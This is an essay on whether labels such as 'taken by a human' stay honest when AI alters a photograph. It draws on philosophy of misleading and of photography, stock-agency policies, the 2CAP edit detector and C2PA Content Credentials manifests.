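# Labels such as "taken by a human" on photographs that AI has altered: when they can honestly be kept, changed or removed

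## What a label such as "taken by a human" claims

A human-authorship label is a statement, shown with a picture, that a person took or made it. Photographers, publishers and film-makers use such labels to distinguish their work from what AI generates. If software alters a photograph after someone has labelled it, the label may describe the earlier version rather than the one the reader sees.

Suppose a news site publishes a photograph of a flooded street with the label "taken by a human" beneath it. A reader opens the page in a browser that automatically improves pictures with an AI model. Before displaying the photograph, the browser sharpens all of it and redraws a shop front that the camera recorded only as a smear. It doesn't change the label, which is ordinary text on the page. The reader therefore sees a crisp shop front that no camera recorded, above a label saying that a human took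 the picture. Neither the site's editors nor the photographer knows about the changes.

If the label stays, the reader may believe the shop front looked the way the altered picture shows it. If the browser deletes the label to be safe and puts nothing in its place, the reader isn't told that a photographer was there or that software changed the picture.

The sharpening has a precedent in Microsoft's Edge browser, which in versions 97 to 121 had a feature that sharpened pictures and adjusted their colour, lighting and contrast. According to Microsoft's *Enhance images enabled (obsolete)*, a page for system administrators, the feature ran automatically on specific web applications unless someone switched it off. Microsoft has since withdrawn it. The closest thing to a precedent for the redrawing is Indigo, a Chrome feature that Google was testing in April 2026. According to Android Authority's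 *What's Google plan for this Chrome tool that replaces images on websites* (2026), Indigo would lay an AI-generated picture over the site's own if the reader clicked for it, but Google had not yet switched on the image generation.

### Four claims in one phrase

A reader could take "taken by a human" in at least four ways:

1. A person operated the camera.
2. A particular, named person deserves the credit.
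3. Nobody used AI on the picture.
4. The picture shows what was in front of the lens.

"Taken by a human" literally means only that a person operated the camera. No later edit can make that false, because it describes a past event. But a large enough edit, a "substantive transformation", can turn the image into something other than the picture that person took. People disagree about how large the edit has to be.

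Credit adds the photographer's name, which an agency can leave out even when somebody plainly took the photograph. *To Authenticity, and Beyond!*, by Collomosse and Parsons of the software company Adobe (2024), describes a reader on social media who can see who took a photograph, when, and how it was modified. The photographer's name appears alongside the list of changes, so giving credit need not imply that nobody altered the picture. Photographers also need reliable ways to show that they created an image themselves, according to the scientist Shruti Agarwal in an article from Adobe Research (2026).

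The claim that nobody used AI is the hardest to define. PetaPixel's *The Race to Find a Universal ‘No AI’ Logo is On* (2026) cites a BBC count of at least eight initiatives offering labels such as "Proudly Human", based on competing definitions. The Authors Guild, an American writers' body, has a "Human Authored" mark for books. Publishers Weekly (2025) reported that the mark allows AI for checking spelling and grammar, brainstorming and research. A notice on the 2024 film *Heretic* ruled out only generative AI. Digital Camera World's *Photographers can now get an "AI-free" badge showing that work is human-made* describes a badge for photographs called AI-Free. The holder may use AI to crop, but not to adjust the lighting, change the look of the picture, or add or remove an object. Applicants fill in a survey, upload part of the work and sign a declaration. They are not asked for the unedited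 camera file, so the badge relies on their honesty.

These labels differ in how much AI they allow because so many ordinary tools now include it. In an Adobe survey of 2,000 creative professionals in the US, the UK and Japan, 39% of the professional photographers said they used AI tools every day in standard editing. The researcher Sasha Luccioni told the BBC that AI use is a spectrum and doesn't fit a simple split between AI and AI-free. "Human" on a label therefore doesn't necessarily mean "no AI", even before a browser handles the photograph.

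In a news photograph, the claim that the picture shows what was in front of the lens probably matters most to readers. Paul Melcher, in an essay on the imaging site Kaptur, argues that the old saying that the camera never lies meant viewers could do without a human witness, because the camera's mechanism was evidence enough. With a label, somebody has to vouch for the picture again, and readers have to decide whether to believe them.

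YouTube's "Captured with a camera" label for videos combines two of the claims. It indicates that a recording came from a camera or similar device and that nobody edited its sound or visuals. The company warns that a missing label doesn't mean that anyone altered the video, since the label appears only when the creator filmed with tools that support it. It also admits that someone can film a screen showing synthetic content. A person operated the camera and nobody edited the recording, but the viewer thinks the camera was filming a real scene.

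Even an honest photograph is not an untouched copy of a scene. According to Greis (2026), in *Is Banning AI in Photo Contests Consistent?*, an ordinary digital sensor records light through colour filters, and software then estimates each pixel's missing colours from its neighbours, before any colour correction. A photographer who warms the white balance to convey a mood is interpreting the scene, but one who changes the markings by which viewers identify an animal's species is misleading them, even without AI. So the claim "taken by a human" becomes definite only once someone says which facts the photograph is supposed to convey. An essay in the photography magazine Aperture goes further, calling the phrase "real photo" incoherent because it can only be a judgment about makers, their techniques and their intentions. Adobe's researchers similarly avoid labelling pictures "real" and try to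 show where a picture came from and what happened to it.

In the flooded street example, the label's literal claim, that a person operated the camera, is still true. The photographer still deserves credit for the picture, though she might not want her name under a shop front she never saw. Whether anyone used AI depends on the version, since the file on the news site's server may be free of it but the one on the reader's screen is not. A news reader is most likely to rely on the claim that the picture shows what was in front of the lens, and that is now false of the version on the screen, at least where the shop front was redrawn.

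In other cases too, one of these claims can be true while another is false. If an editor cuts out a blue sky by hand and pastes in a stormy one, no AI was involved, but the picture shows the wrong weather. LightRocket's *What the EU's New AI Labelling Law Means for Photographers* describes the reverse case. A photographer copied one of his own 1980s pictures of mujahideen fighters in Afghanistan out of a publication and cleaned it up with AI. According to the friend who tells the story, this changed nothing in the content. Facebook showed the picture with an AI label, and some of the photographer's friends began to doubt it. The label was correct that AI had been used, but it gave people a false idea of where the picture came from.

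### Who can change the picture or the label

Six parties can do so. The first is the photographer, along with her camera, since a phone may merge several exposures into one frame before she has seen any of them. The second is the editing program, which changes pixels at her request and may also add a note to the file about the tools she used. The third is the publisher, who crops and retouches the picture and, in the flood example, writes the caption.

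A platform, such as a social network or an online marketplace, often stands between the publisher and the reader. It may compress the picture, strip information out of the file, attach its own AI label or alter the picture itself. Foley (2026), in *From Tinder and Reddit to Amazon, unwanted AI images*, reported users' complaints that platforms had generated or edited photos without their consent.

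The viewer's software (the browser, app, operating system or display) can alter a photograph after it is published, where no one else can see the change. In *Edge's Super-Res Image Enhancement*, a Microsoft employee who blogs as ericlaw (2022) noted that, as of October that year, a website could not opt its pages out of Edge's enhancement. A publisher could therefore vouch for a label but have no control over the picture shown beside it.

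Finally, readers can alter photographs themselves. Google's *The new era of browsing* says that a reader using Chrome can type a prompt and have Google's AI transform images in the current browser window. Google's help page *Edit images from the web in Gemini in Chrome* leaves users to decide whether to rely on or publish the result. Vargas (2026), in *Gem Browser imagines an internet where every website is yours to redesign*, describes a browser that rebuilds whole web pages around the reader's prompts. Readers who ask for a change know about it, but they may send a screenshot to someone who doesn't.

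### Text, metadata and watermarks

A label can accompany a photograph in three ways. The simplest is visible text, on the page or laid over the picture. Anyone can read it, but because nothing links it to the pixels, anyone who controls the page can delete it or type it under a different photograph.

Metadata is information stored in the image file but not visible in the picture. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *IPTC photo metadata properties* lists fields including the date of creation, a caption, the caption writer's name and a code for the type of source. Software can also sign metadata cryptographically and include a hash, a short value computed from the pixels. If any pixel changes, the hash no longer matches. C2PA, an open technical standard named after the industry coalition that writes it, uses this method for signed records of a picture's history. However, metadata is easy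 to remove. Collomosse and Parsons wrote in 2024 that all social media sites routinely stripped C2PA metadata from the images passing through them. In August 2026, Agarwal wrote that "many platforms" remove metadata during upload.

A watermark is a visible or invisible signal in a picture's pixels that marks its origin. An invisible one can hold a few hundred bits at most, too little for a full history, so it usually contains an identifier that software can use to look up the record elsewhere. Good watermarks survive resizing, compression and even screenshots, but a determined attacker can remove one or copy it into another picture.

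In the flood example, the text would stay where it was. The metadata would stay in the file that the site sent and describe that file correctly, but the reader would be looking at a different picture. The watermark might well survive the sharpening, and would then lead to the record of a photograph without the redrawn shop front. To keep an altered picture from being matched with the original's record, Collomosse and Parsons compare the picture with a stored "fingerprint" of the original, a compact description of its appearance. They trained the fingerprint to be unaffected by resizing and compression but sensitive to changes in content.

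### Conventional and generative edits

A conventional edit calculates new pixel values from the ones the camera recorded, for instance by brightening them, averaging them or copying a patch to another part of the picture. In a generative edit, a model generates content that the camera did not record, using patterns it learned from other pictures.

The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, keeps a list called *Digital Source Type* of codes that photo software can write into a file. One code is for edits that people make with non-generative tools. Another is for changes by algorithm that leave the main content alone, such as sharpening and noise reduction. A third is for edits with generative AI, such as inpainting (filling an area inside the picture) and outpainting (extending it past its edges). The code for algorithmic changes is written for changes that a human "initiated or configured".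 It is an awkward fit for an edit that software makes automatically, without anyone asking for it on that picture, unless leaving a browser on its default settings counts as configuring the edit.

The distinction concerns method, and different methods can give nearly the same result. A photographer writing for Fstoppers in 2024 used Photoshop's generative AI to remove a small highlight at the edge of a frame. He thought he could have achieved almost exactly the same result with the clone tool, which copies neighbouring pixels, in a little more time. The amount of change is also a poor guide to its importance. Richard Zhang of Adobe observes that raising a picture's resolution can generate many pixels while barely changing the content, whereas a small edit to someone's expression affects few pixels and can matter enormously.

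Six edits span most of this range:

- Removing a dust spot. Dust on the sensor leaves a small dark blot, easiest to see in a plain sky. The program covers it with a patch of nearby sky, or a model fills the gap.
- Reducing noise. A photograph from a dim room is full of speckle. Software averages neighbouring pixels to smooth it, or a neural network estimates what the picture would look like without it.
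- Enlarging a blurred number plate. A car in the background has a plate too small and soft to read. An upscaling model produces a larger plate with sharp characters, choosing ones that would plausibly give that blur.
- Translating a street sign inside the picture. Software finds the lettering, erases it and paints the words in the reader's language on the same sign, in a similar typeface.
- Replacing a sky. The program separates the sky from the roofs and trees and puts in another, which may come from a different photograph or from a model. An editor with patience can do this by hand.
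- Changing a person's teeth. The software whitens them, straightens them or closes a gap, and leaves the rest of the face as the camera recorded it.

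## Whether keeping or removing the label is honest after an AI edit

### iStock's AI-free library

iStock, a stock-photo agency that belongs to Getty Images, licenses pictures that photographers upload. In October 2026 it was advertising its library as "always AI-free" while encouraging customers to alter the pictures with AI. Juniper (2026), in *“Always AI-free” says iStock*, objected to the contrast in Digital Camera World, and used the company's AI service to make a picture of a hot pink bath.

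iStock's promise covers only its library. The company tells customers that it doesn't accept AI-generated content from contributors. It also keeps pictures that customers generate or modify with its AI service out of the library, so nobody else can license them. iStock's *Navigating the Risks of AI‑Generated Images in Stock Photo Libraries* presents this as an advantage over Adobe Stock, where iStock estimates that about 225 million AI images make up over a third of the collection. It warns that customers of such libraries could unknowingly license an AI picture.

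iStock's AI tools let customers make large changes to its library photographs. According to iStock, customers have been able to edit these photographs on the site since March 2024 and to replace a whole background from a written description since June 2025. They can also highlight an area and describe a new object to put there, remove an object and let AI fill the gap, or extend the picture past its edges. A later upgrade lets them type the change they want. They must license the original photograph before downloading the altered one. The tools don't work on editorial pictures, such as news and sport.

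iStock's instructions for these tools describe the sizes and legal protection of the altered picture but mention no label on it. According to iTnews' *Getty Images advocates for regulatory and industry action for AI-generated images*, Getty promised a watermark on previews of AI-generated images and a metadata field identifying them. It's unclear whether a real photograph with an AI background counts. Adobe is more explicit about one of its advertising tools: according to Adobe's *C2PA metadata in Creative Studio*, the program attaches a C2PA record to images that someone generates or edits with generative AI.

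In *iStock's New Research Offers Guidance on the Effective Use of AI‑Generated Images* (2024), Getty Images told businesses to label AI-generated content clearly so that audiences wouldn't feel misled, and reported that nearly 90% of people wanted to know whether AI had created an image. The guidance also recommends using AI to add, replace or remove parts of stock photographs, but doesn't mention labels for the results.

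Suppose a hotel licenses a photograph of a swimming pool, uses the tool to turn the car park behind it into a beach, and publishes the result with the caption "Photo from an AI-free library". iStock has kept its promise, because the altered copy never enters the library. The hotel's caption is also true, at least if "photo" means the one it licensed, but guests will expect a beach where there is a car park.

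### Misleading people with a true statement

Philosophers distinguish lying from misleading. Jennifer Saul, in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), defines a lie roughly as saying something you believe to be false while vouching for its truth. Someone can mislead without lying. In one of her examples, a man wants to kill a dinner guest who has a severe peanut allergy, so he cooks with peanut oil. When the guest asks about peanuts, he truthfully says he didn't put any in.

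Saul argues that misleading people is generally as bad as lying to them, other things being equal, so taking care to avoid a lie makes the act no better. She makes exceptions for special settings such as courtrooms, where a lawyer can be expected to ask the next question. Jonathan Adler's *Lying, Deceiving, or Falsely Implicating* (1997) examines a traditional reply, that listeners bear some responsibility for the conclusions they draw. That reply seems weak for photographs. A hotel guest could perhaps ask about the beach, but someone reading the news has no practical way to ask about a shop front.

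Paul Grice explained in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) how a true statement can convey something false. Listeners assume that a speaker is being relevant and giving as much information as the occasion needs, and they use that assumption to work out what else she must mean. Grice called this extra meaning an implicature. In one of his examples, a teacher writes a reference for a philosophy student that praises only his English and his attendance. The reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy. A speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a few words, as the teacher could by writing that the student is also a fine philosopher.

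A label beneath a photograph works in much the same way. Readers assume that "taken by a human" describes the picture they are looking at. If the browser has redrawn part of that picture, the label still describes the photographer's work correctly, but what it implies about the picture on the screen is false. A slightly different wording could make the label itself false. In "this picture was taken by a human", "this" probably refers to the version on the screen, and whether a human took that version depends on how much the software changed.

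Paltering means deliberately using true statements to create a false impression. Todd Rogers and colleagues studied it in *Artful Paltering* (2017), with two pilot studies and six experiments, mostly about negotiation. People who paltered tended to defend themselves by pointing out that their words were true, while the people they misled cared about the false impression and judged paltering especially harshly when it answered a direct question. Negotiators who paltered got better terms than honest ones, but risked a failed deal and a damaged reputation.

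These results fit the hotel well, particularly if a guest had asked whether the beach was real. They fit the flood example less well, because lying and paltering both require someone who knows the truth. The news site doesn't know that the reader's browser has redrawn the shop front, so it is honest even though its label misleads her. The company that makes the browser, however, knows that its software redraws pictures and leaves other people's labels beneath them, even if it knows nothing about this photograph.

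### Keeping, removing or replacing the label

The simplest course is to leave the label alone, since its literal claim is still true. This also respects the publisher, who wrote the caption and didn't ask a browser company to edit it. Leaving the label seems clearly right when the AI has only removed a dust spot, since no reader would trust the picture less if she knew about the edit.

But the reader of the flood story may trust the shop front because of the label. If she checks with the photographer, who will confirm that the label is accurate, she could become more confident in a detail that no camera recorded.

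Silently removing the label stops it from giving this false reassurance. A browser company can no longer be sure that the label fits the picture, and people don't normally have a duty to repeat claims they can't vouch for. Deleting a statement also isn't the same as denying it. But the reader loses a true fact about who took the photograph, and the invented shop front looks as convincing as before.

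Saying nothing can also mislead readers who have reason to expect to be told. If a site labels every camera photograph, readers may take the one unlabelled picture for an AI image, though experiments would be needed to show how many do, whereas a missing label means nothing on a site that never labels its photographs. Whether it misleads readers to leave the edit itself unmentioned also depends on custom. Readers of a news site don't expect anyone to have redrawn a shop front, so they will assume that nobody did. Visitors to an app where everybody uses a beauty filter are much less likely to assume that a photograph is unaltered.

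It also matters who removes the label, and why. A photographer may want her label off a version that she no longer considers hers. A platform may strip metadata from every upload to save space. A seller may delete the label so that buyers won't ask which parts of the picture are real. The motive affects how much blame someone deserves, but not how badly readers are informed, since they see the same thing in each case. I think who should act depends more on knowledge than on motive, because whoever altered the picture can say what changed, while a platform that merely passes it on often can't. Whether the law permits the removal is a separate question.

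Replacing the human-authorship label with an AI label is cautious, since it at least warns readers, and it follows the spirit of iStock's advice to businesses. However, a reader who sees only "AI" may conclude that no camera was used and perhaps that the flood never happened. The photographer in LightRocket's account had this problem when his friends began to doubt a real picture from Afghanistan. For news, that could be the worse mistake, because it gives people a reason to dismiss something that happened. An AI label on a photograph can therefore mislead in the same way as a human-authorship label on an altered one, because each gives only half of the picture's history and readers have to guess the rest.

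A publisher or browser company could instead state both facts, as in "photo by a person, altered by software". In Grice's terms, the second half cancels the false implicature of the first. Cambridge University's alumni magazine, CAM, did something similar for *Eyes wide shut* (Jolin, 2026), an article about AI imagery. The credits name the writer, an image analyst and a generative AI tool, and then add that "CAM is made by humans".

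This wording is vague. Software alters almost every digital photograph, so the phrase could describe a removed dust spot or an invented building. The reader of the flood story would probably think of brightness and contrast, and would still trust the shop front. "AI redrew the shop front" would be much more useful to her, but the browser company can write that only if its software records what it changed. The company also cannot know whether a person took the photograph, so it would do better to attribute that claim, for example by writing, "The publisher labelled this photo as taken by a human. Your browser has since redrawn part of it."

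Starling Lab's *What Should a Nutrition Label for Synthetic Media Say?* (2026) describes a more detailed version. The lab, a joint project of Stanford University and the University of Southern California, built a prototype that lists the source material, any use of generative AI, whether anyone can authenticate the sources, later modifications, and the areas where a reconstruction is uncertain. To avoid overwhelming viewers, it shows a coloured badge first, a summary after one tap, and the complete record for experts. Test users ignored the badge until they wanted it, as the lab had hoped, but this also means that a viewer who suspects nothing may never look at it.

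Of these four courses, only stating both facts lets readers know that a photographer was there and that the picture has changed. It is the most honest choice for an edit that matters. For an edit that doesn't matter, the notice adds clutter, and readers who see it on every picture may stop reading it. Someone therefore has to decide which edits matter.

### Tests for a substantive transformation

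The amount of pixel change is the easiest thing to measure, because software can count the altered pixels, or add up how much their values have changed, without analysing what the picture shows. One of Starling Lab's sample labels includes a figure of this kind, with about 60% of the visible content coming from source imagery. But this measure misses a case the lab also describes, in which an AI tool infers a three-dimensional scene from a flat photograph. Every pixel in the result comes from the original, but a model has estimated how far away everything is, and an investigator might care about those distances more than anything else in the picture.

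Another test is whether anyone used a generative tool. Stocksy, a stock agency, bars its contributors from using generative AI even to remove a logo, but lets them remove it with the clone tool, the healing brush or a fill that samples from the same photograph. Stocksy worries that generative edits could weaken copyright, and that clients would lose trust in the agency if they found a picture flagged "Made with AI".

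The rule is clear, which matters a lot when an agency has many contributors. But a buyer can't tell from the picture how the logo was removed, and its absence misleads her equally either way. The rule is also hard to enforce. Stocksy admits that both detection software and human reviewers can make mistakes, and its editors who suspect AI ask contributors which tools they used.

A third possible test is whether the edit changes what the picture conveys about its subject. This catches a changed facial expression that a pixel count would miss. But what a picture conveys depends on how someone uses it. Adding a stormy sky changes the meaning of a photograph in a weather report, but perhaps not in an advertisement for umbrellas. The person who decides may also want to keep the label.

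Asking what a reasonable viewer would want to know is closer to asking whether a label misleads, because misleading depends on what people come to believe. But viewers want different things. Starling Lab says that the stakes differ between a museum exhibit and a courtroom presentation, and acknowledges that it hasn't decided who should define a "significant" edit. Its answer for now is to disclose everything. Surveys don't resolve this either. iStock's figure of nearly 90% is about images that AI created, and those respondents might not care whether AI removed a dust spot.

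### Whether the detail still depends on the scene

In *Transparent Pictures* (1984), the philosopher Kendall Walton argued that when we look at a photograph of a dead ancestor, we literally see that person, though indirectly, much as we see things through a mirror or telescope. The picture looks as it does because of how the person looked, regardless of what anyone believed about his appearance.

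Walton imagined an explorer who returns from the jungle with pictures of a dinosaur. If the pictures are sketches, he might have hallucinated the animal and drawn what he thought he saw. If they are photographs, his beliefs make no difference, because the camera would have recorded an empty jungle if there had been no dinosaur.

Walton argued that mechanical dependence on a scene isn't enough to let people see it. A machine could print a description of whatever stood in front of it, but nobody would say that its readers saw the scene. He thought that seeing preserves the similarities between things themselves, and pointed to people's mistakes as evidence. A reader might confuse "house" with "hearse" because the words look alike, while someone looking at a house is more likely to mistake it for a barn.

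This suggests testing an edit by asking whether the detail would look different if the scene had been different. The redrawn shop front fails this test because many different shops could have produced the same smear, and the model would have drawn the same crisp front for all of them. The model differs from the hallucinating explorer because no person's beliefs intervened, but the fine detail still comes from patterns in other pictures rather than from the street.

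In *On the Epistemic Value of Photographs* (2004), Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin rejected Walton's main claim. They argued that ordinary seeing tells us where an object is in relation to our own bodies, and that a photograph doesn't. In their view, photographs are valuable because they carry information about how things looked, and because viewers believe that photographs in general do so. The test still holds despite this criticism, since an invented shop front carries no information about the real one. Their account also suggests that if viewers learn that crisp detail is often invented, they may lose confidence even in photographs that nobody altered.

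The test has limits. On a strict reading, a photograph fails even if the only edit was to cover a dust spot with a patch cloned from the sky beside it, because the patch shows a different piece of sky. A photograph of a staged scene passes, because the camera faithfully recorded what the photographer arranged.

### The six edits compared

The table applies all five tests to the sample edits. "Yes" means that the edit is a substantive transformation by that test.

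| Edit | Amount of pixel change | Generative tool | Change of meaning | Reasonable viewer would want to know | Detail no longer depends on the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a dust spot | No | Only if a model fills the gap | No | No | Strictly yes, for a few pixels of sky |
| Reducing noise | Yes by number of pixels, no by size of change | No for averaging, arguable for a neural network | Rarely | Rarely | Only where a network invents texture |
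| Enlarging a blurred number plate | No, as a share of the whole picture | Yes | Yes, if anyone reads the plate | Yes | Yes |
| Translating a street sign | No | Usually | Not the message, but perhaps the apparent place | Yes | Partly |
| Replacing a sky | Yes | Only if a model made the new sky | Yes, where the weather matters | Yes in news, less so in an advertisement | Yes |
| Changing a person's teeth | No | Depends on the tool | Depends on the use | Yes on a dating profile, perhaps not in a family portrait | Partly for whitening, yes for closing a gap |

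Altering the number plate could lead the police to the wrong driver, which supports Richard Zhang's point that a small edit can matter enormously. Noise reduction, by contrast, can alter nearly every pixel without misleading anyone.

The generative-tool test gives the wrong answer for the dust spot and the sky. As with Stocksy's logos, it treats the same result differently depending on the tool used.

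The translated sign is the most awkward case for Walton's test. If the sign had carried different words, the translation would have been different too, so the new lettering depends on the scene. But a program can make mistakes that nobody would make by looking at the building, such as translating the French *cave*, a cellar, as "cave". The new sign is therefore closer to Walton's printed description than to a photograph. A tourist may be glad of the translation, but she should know that the real sign is in another language.

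The best standard for deciding whether a label misleads is probably what a reasonable viewer would take it to mean, since a label does harm only through what people believe. Walton's test is also needed, because viewers can't ask about invented detail that they have no reason to suspect. The use of a generative tool is a better reason to check a picture, or to record what happened to it, than to remove the label.

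### Measuring camera traces and scene content separately

Software that chooses labels automatically would need to distinguish changes in how a photograph was processed from changes in what it shows. In *Beyond Real or Fake*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) present 2CAP, a system that measures the two separately. They argue that a single verdict of "real" or "fake" conflates how a picture was processed with how accurate it is, since an AI tool can restyle a photograph without changing the people or objects in it.

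2CAP uses two neural networks that each turn a picture into a list of numbers. One responds to traces that cameras and later processing leave in the pixels. The researchers trained it to produce similar lists for camera photographs, including slightly altered copies of the same photograph and pictures from the same sensor, and different lists for AI-edited pictures. The training examples included AI-edited versions of the same photographs, so the network couldn't succeed just by recognising what was in them. The other network, an existing model called SigLIP2, represents the content of the scene.

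Given an altered picture and a trusted original, the system compares their lists in each channel by cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here *a* and *b* are the two lists, and a result of 1 means they point in the same direction. The calculation gives one score for camera traces and another for scene content. Photographs that AI had restyled, for example by changing the blur or the colour temperature, scored low for camera traces and high for content. Camera photographs with only mild processing scored high on both. Scores varied more for pictures in which AI had inserted, removed or replaced something, because some of those edits were small and others covered large regions.

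2CAP can also sort a single picture, without the original, into one of four classes: camera photograph, AI-retouched, locally altered or fully synthetic. Li and colleagues tested it on 3,200 pictures, 800 from each class. It achieved an F1 score of 0.906, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms. The best of ten other detectors reached 0.767, although they hadn't all had the same training. 2CAP scored 0.781 using only scene content and 0.775 using only camera traces, so the two kinds of evidence do seem to complement each other.

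The system did best on retouched pictures, at 0.964, but these all came from one dataset, and it may have learned some of that dataset's peculiarities. It did worst on camera photographs, at 0.836. On VISION, a collection of camera photographs that the researchers had kept out of training, its error score was 0.394, the highest of the methods compared, while the best method's was 0.095. A platform that relied on such a system might remove human-authorship labels from genuine photographs.

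In another experiment, the researchers gave four general-purpose AI models from OpenAI and Google the two scores and a map of the changed areas, and asked them what had changed within each of 400 pairs of pictures. The extra evidence raised the models' accuracy in naming the type of change by 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points. GPT-4o was the most accurate with the evidence, at 89.8%, up from 84.4% without it. The researchers then applied a mock policy that rejected certain edits to people or sensitive subjects. Human annotators had rejected 35 of the 400 pairs. The system using GPT-4o caught 94.3% of those with the extra evidence, and 88.6% without it.

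A noise filter would probably lower the camera score and barely change the content score, as a sensible labelling rule requires. Invented characters on a number plate are harder to detect. Li and colleagues warn that a high content score doesn't rule out a small local edit, and a few characters on a distant car could easily be too small to affect it. The comparison also requires the original photograph, which a browser has just after downloading the picture but someone who receives a screenshot does not.

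## How Content Credentials record a camera photograph and its later edits

Each camera or program that uses Content Credentials records what it did at the time and signs the entry, whereas a detector such as 2CAP has to infer a picture's history from its pixels. The signed entries, called manifests, are usually stored inside the picture file. According to C2PA's explainer, the signature comes from the hardware or software that did the work, not from the person using it.

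### Hashes and signatures

C2PA uses standard functions such as SHA-256 to compute hashes, short values that reveal any change to a file. SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit value. Anyone can recalculate this value, and the chance that an altered file happens to produce the old one is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

A digital signature shows who vouched for some data and whether anyone has changed it since. The signer keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key, with a certificate identifying the signer. The signer computes the signature from the data and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't use it to produce a new one.

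A camera that supports C2PA combines the two as follows:

1. It hashes the picture file, leaving out the space where the manifest will go.
2. It writes a set of assertions, which are individual statements about the picture. One contains the hash, and others might give the time or the camera model.
3. It hashes each assertion and lists the results in a summary, the claim.
4. It signs the claim with its private key and stores everything in the file as a manifest.

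In symbols, let *B* be the bytes of the picture, *H* the hash function, and *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on the assertions. Then:

- *a*₁ contains *H*(*B*)
- the claim *C* contains *H*(*a*₁), *H*(*a*₂), …
- the signature is *S* = Sign(private key, *C*)

A checking program first confirms that the signature *S* matches the claim *C*. It then hashes the assertions again, followed by the picture, and compares each result with the stored hash. If someone has altered a pixel, the last comparison fails. If they also change the stored hash of the picture to hide this, the assertion containing it no longer matches the claim. If they then change the claim to match, the signature no longer matches the claim, and they can't repair it without the camera's private key.

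The hash depends on the file's bytes, not on how the picture looks, so saving the photograph with slightly stronger compression breaks the match just as replacing the sky would. C2PA (2026) calls this hash-based link a hard binding in version 2.3 of its technical specification. A watermark or fingerprint provides only a soft binding, which C2PA doesn't allow as a substitute for the hash.

The signer doesn't vouch for everything in its manifest. The claim lists "created" assertions separately from "gathered" ones. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions* explains that created assertions count as the signer's own statements. The signer only passes on gathered assertions, and C2PA gives information typed in by a person as an example. If a photographer entered "taken by a human" in her camera's menu, the signature would show that nobody had since changed those words,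 but not that the camera maker had confirmed them. The core standard doesn't cover people's identity, although extensions to it do.

### One photograph from capture to export

Suppose the photographer of the flooded street uses a camera that signs its pictures. She crops the photograph on her laptop and sends it to the news site. A designer there uses generative AI to remove a tree from the background, then exports a smaller copy for the web.

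When a camera takes a photograph, it writes an assertion listing its actions. The list has one entry, *c2pa.created*, with the time and the IPTC source type *digitalCapture*, the code for a picture that a digital camera took of a real scene. The camera signs this assertion in a manifest, here called the camera manifest.

When the photographer opens the file on her laptop, her editing program checks it against the camera manifest. After she crops and exports the picture, the program writes a crop manifest with a hash of the cropped version. This manifest lists the camera's file as an ingredient, C2PA's term for an existing file that goes into a new one, and marks it as the parent. It also lists the actions *c2pa.opened* and *c2pa.cropped*. The program copies the camera manifest into the new file to keep the earlier history.

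The designer's program does the same with the cropped file. For the tree, it can follow a worked example in C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026). The example records the action as *c2pa.edited* and the source type as *compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia*, which means that someone has changed the picture with a generative model. It also records the edited area as a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 high, starting 320 pixels from the left and 85 from the top, and includes a note that the AI removed a tree. An app could use these coordinates to outline the altered area for readers.

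A single manifest can record several actions. In its implementation guidance, C2PA recommends making manifests as infrequently as possible, at significant events such as creation or export, because signing takes work and may require online services. The designer's program would therefore record the removal and the resizing in one manifest at export.

| Stage | Signer | Actions | Source type |
|---|---|---|---|
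| Capture | Camera | *created* | *digitalCapture* |
| Crop | Photographer's editing program | *opened*, *cropped* | *humanEdits* |
| Generative removal | Designer's editing program | *opened*, *edited*, with the rectangle | *compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia* |
| Export | Designer's editing program, in the same manifest | *resized* | None needed |

This record contains the information needed for an honest label. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) points out that one file can distinguish an original made by a person from a later edit made with AI. The news site could write, "Captured with a camera. AI later removed a tree from the background."

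The designer's program can also add a separate AI disclosure, new in the standard, that gives the type of model and optionally its name and the degree of human oversight, such as "prompt_guided". The program may include the prompt, though C2PA warns that prompts can contain personal information. It may also leave out the rectangle, since some editing tools don't work in clearly defined areas. Readers would then learn that AI changed something, but not where.

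A product that turns the record into a label also has to check the action listed beside each code. C2PA defines the code *trainedAlgorithmicMedia* as meaning a picture made entirely by a model, but one of its examples uses the same code for an AI enhancement of an existing file. There the code apparently describes only the enhancement. A website that searched for the code and ignored the action would label a real photograph enhanced this way as wholly AI-generated.

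The exported file contains three manifests but only one picture. A checker can hash that picture and compare it with the export manifest, but it can't do the same for the camera's original because the file doesn't include it. Each program therefore validates an ingredient file when adding it and records the result, according to C2PA's explainer. A reader has to trust the editing program's check that the camera manifest belonged to the photographer's file. A manifest can also include a thumbnail of the earlier version, which might show the tree.

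### Edits by programs that don't sign

If the designer had used a program that knows nothing about C2PA, the result would depend on what it did with the old manifests.

An editing program might change the pixels but leave the manifests in the file. The hash then no longer matches, and a checker rejects the manifest with an error code such as *assertion.dataHash.mismatch*. The code doesn't show what changed. According to C2PA, the mismatch doesn't show whether someone modified the picture or the manifest belongs to a different picture. Apps should not display information from an invalid manifest. If they do, they must warn the reader and not attribute the information to the signer.

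This rule prevents a camera label from staying on a picture it may no longer describe. But readers also lose the label after harmless changes, because an unsigned edit that removes a dust spot invalidates the camera's record as completely as one that adds an invented shop front.

If the program discards the manifests, as many platforms do, the checker reports only that it found no Content Credentials, unless a watermark or fingerprint leads it to a copy of the record.

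Third, someone might edit the picture in a program that doesn't sign, then open and export it in one that does. C2PA's explainer gives the example of a crop and argues that the new signer implicitly vouches for it, so people who trust that signer can still trust the picture. This seems reasonable for a crop, but if the first program had used AI to erase the tree, the final file would also have a valid signature and no entry for the removal. The record should include the failed check on the ingredient, but a reader who sees only a badge for the final result could easily miss it.

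Changes that a browser makes when displaying a picture don't affect the file at all, so the check on the file still passes.

### Who can redact an assertion

A photographer may have good reasons to remove part of a record. C2PA's explainer gives the example of a human rights defender who films police violence and sends the footage to an organisation, which removes information about her before using it as evidence. The standard allows this through redaction, which removes an assertion from an earlier manifest when someone uses the file as an ingredient.

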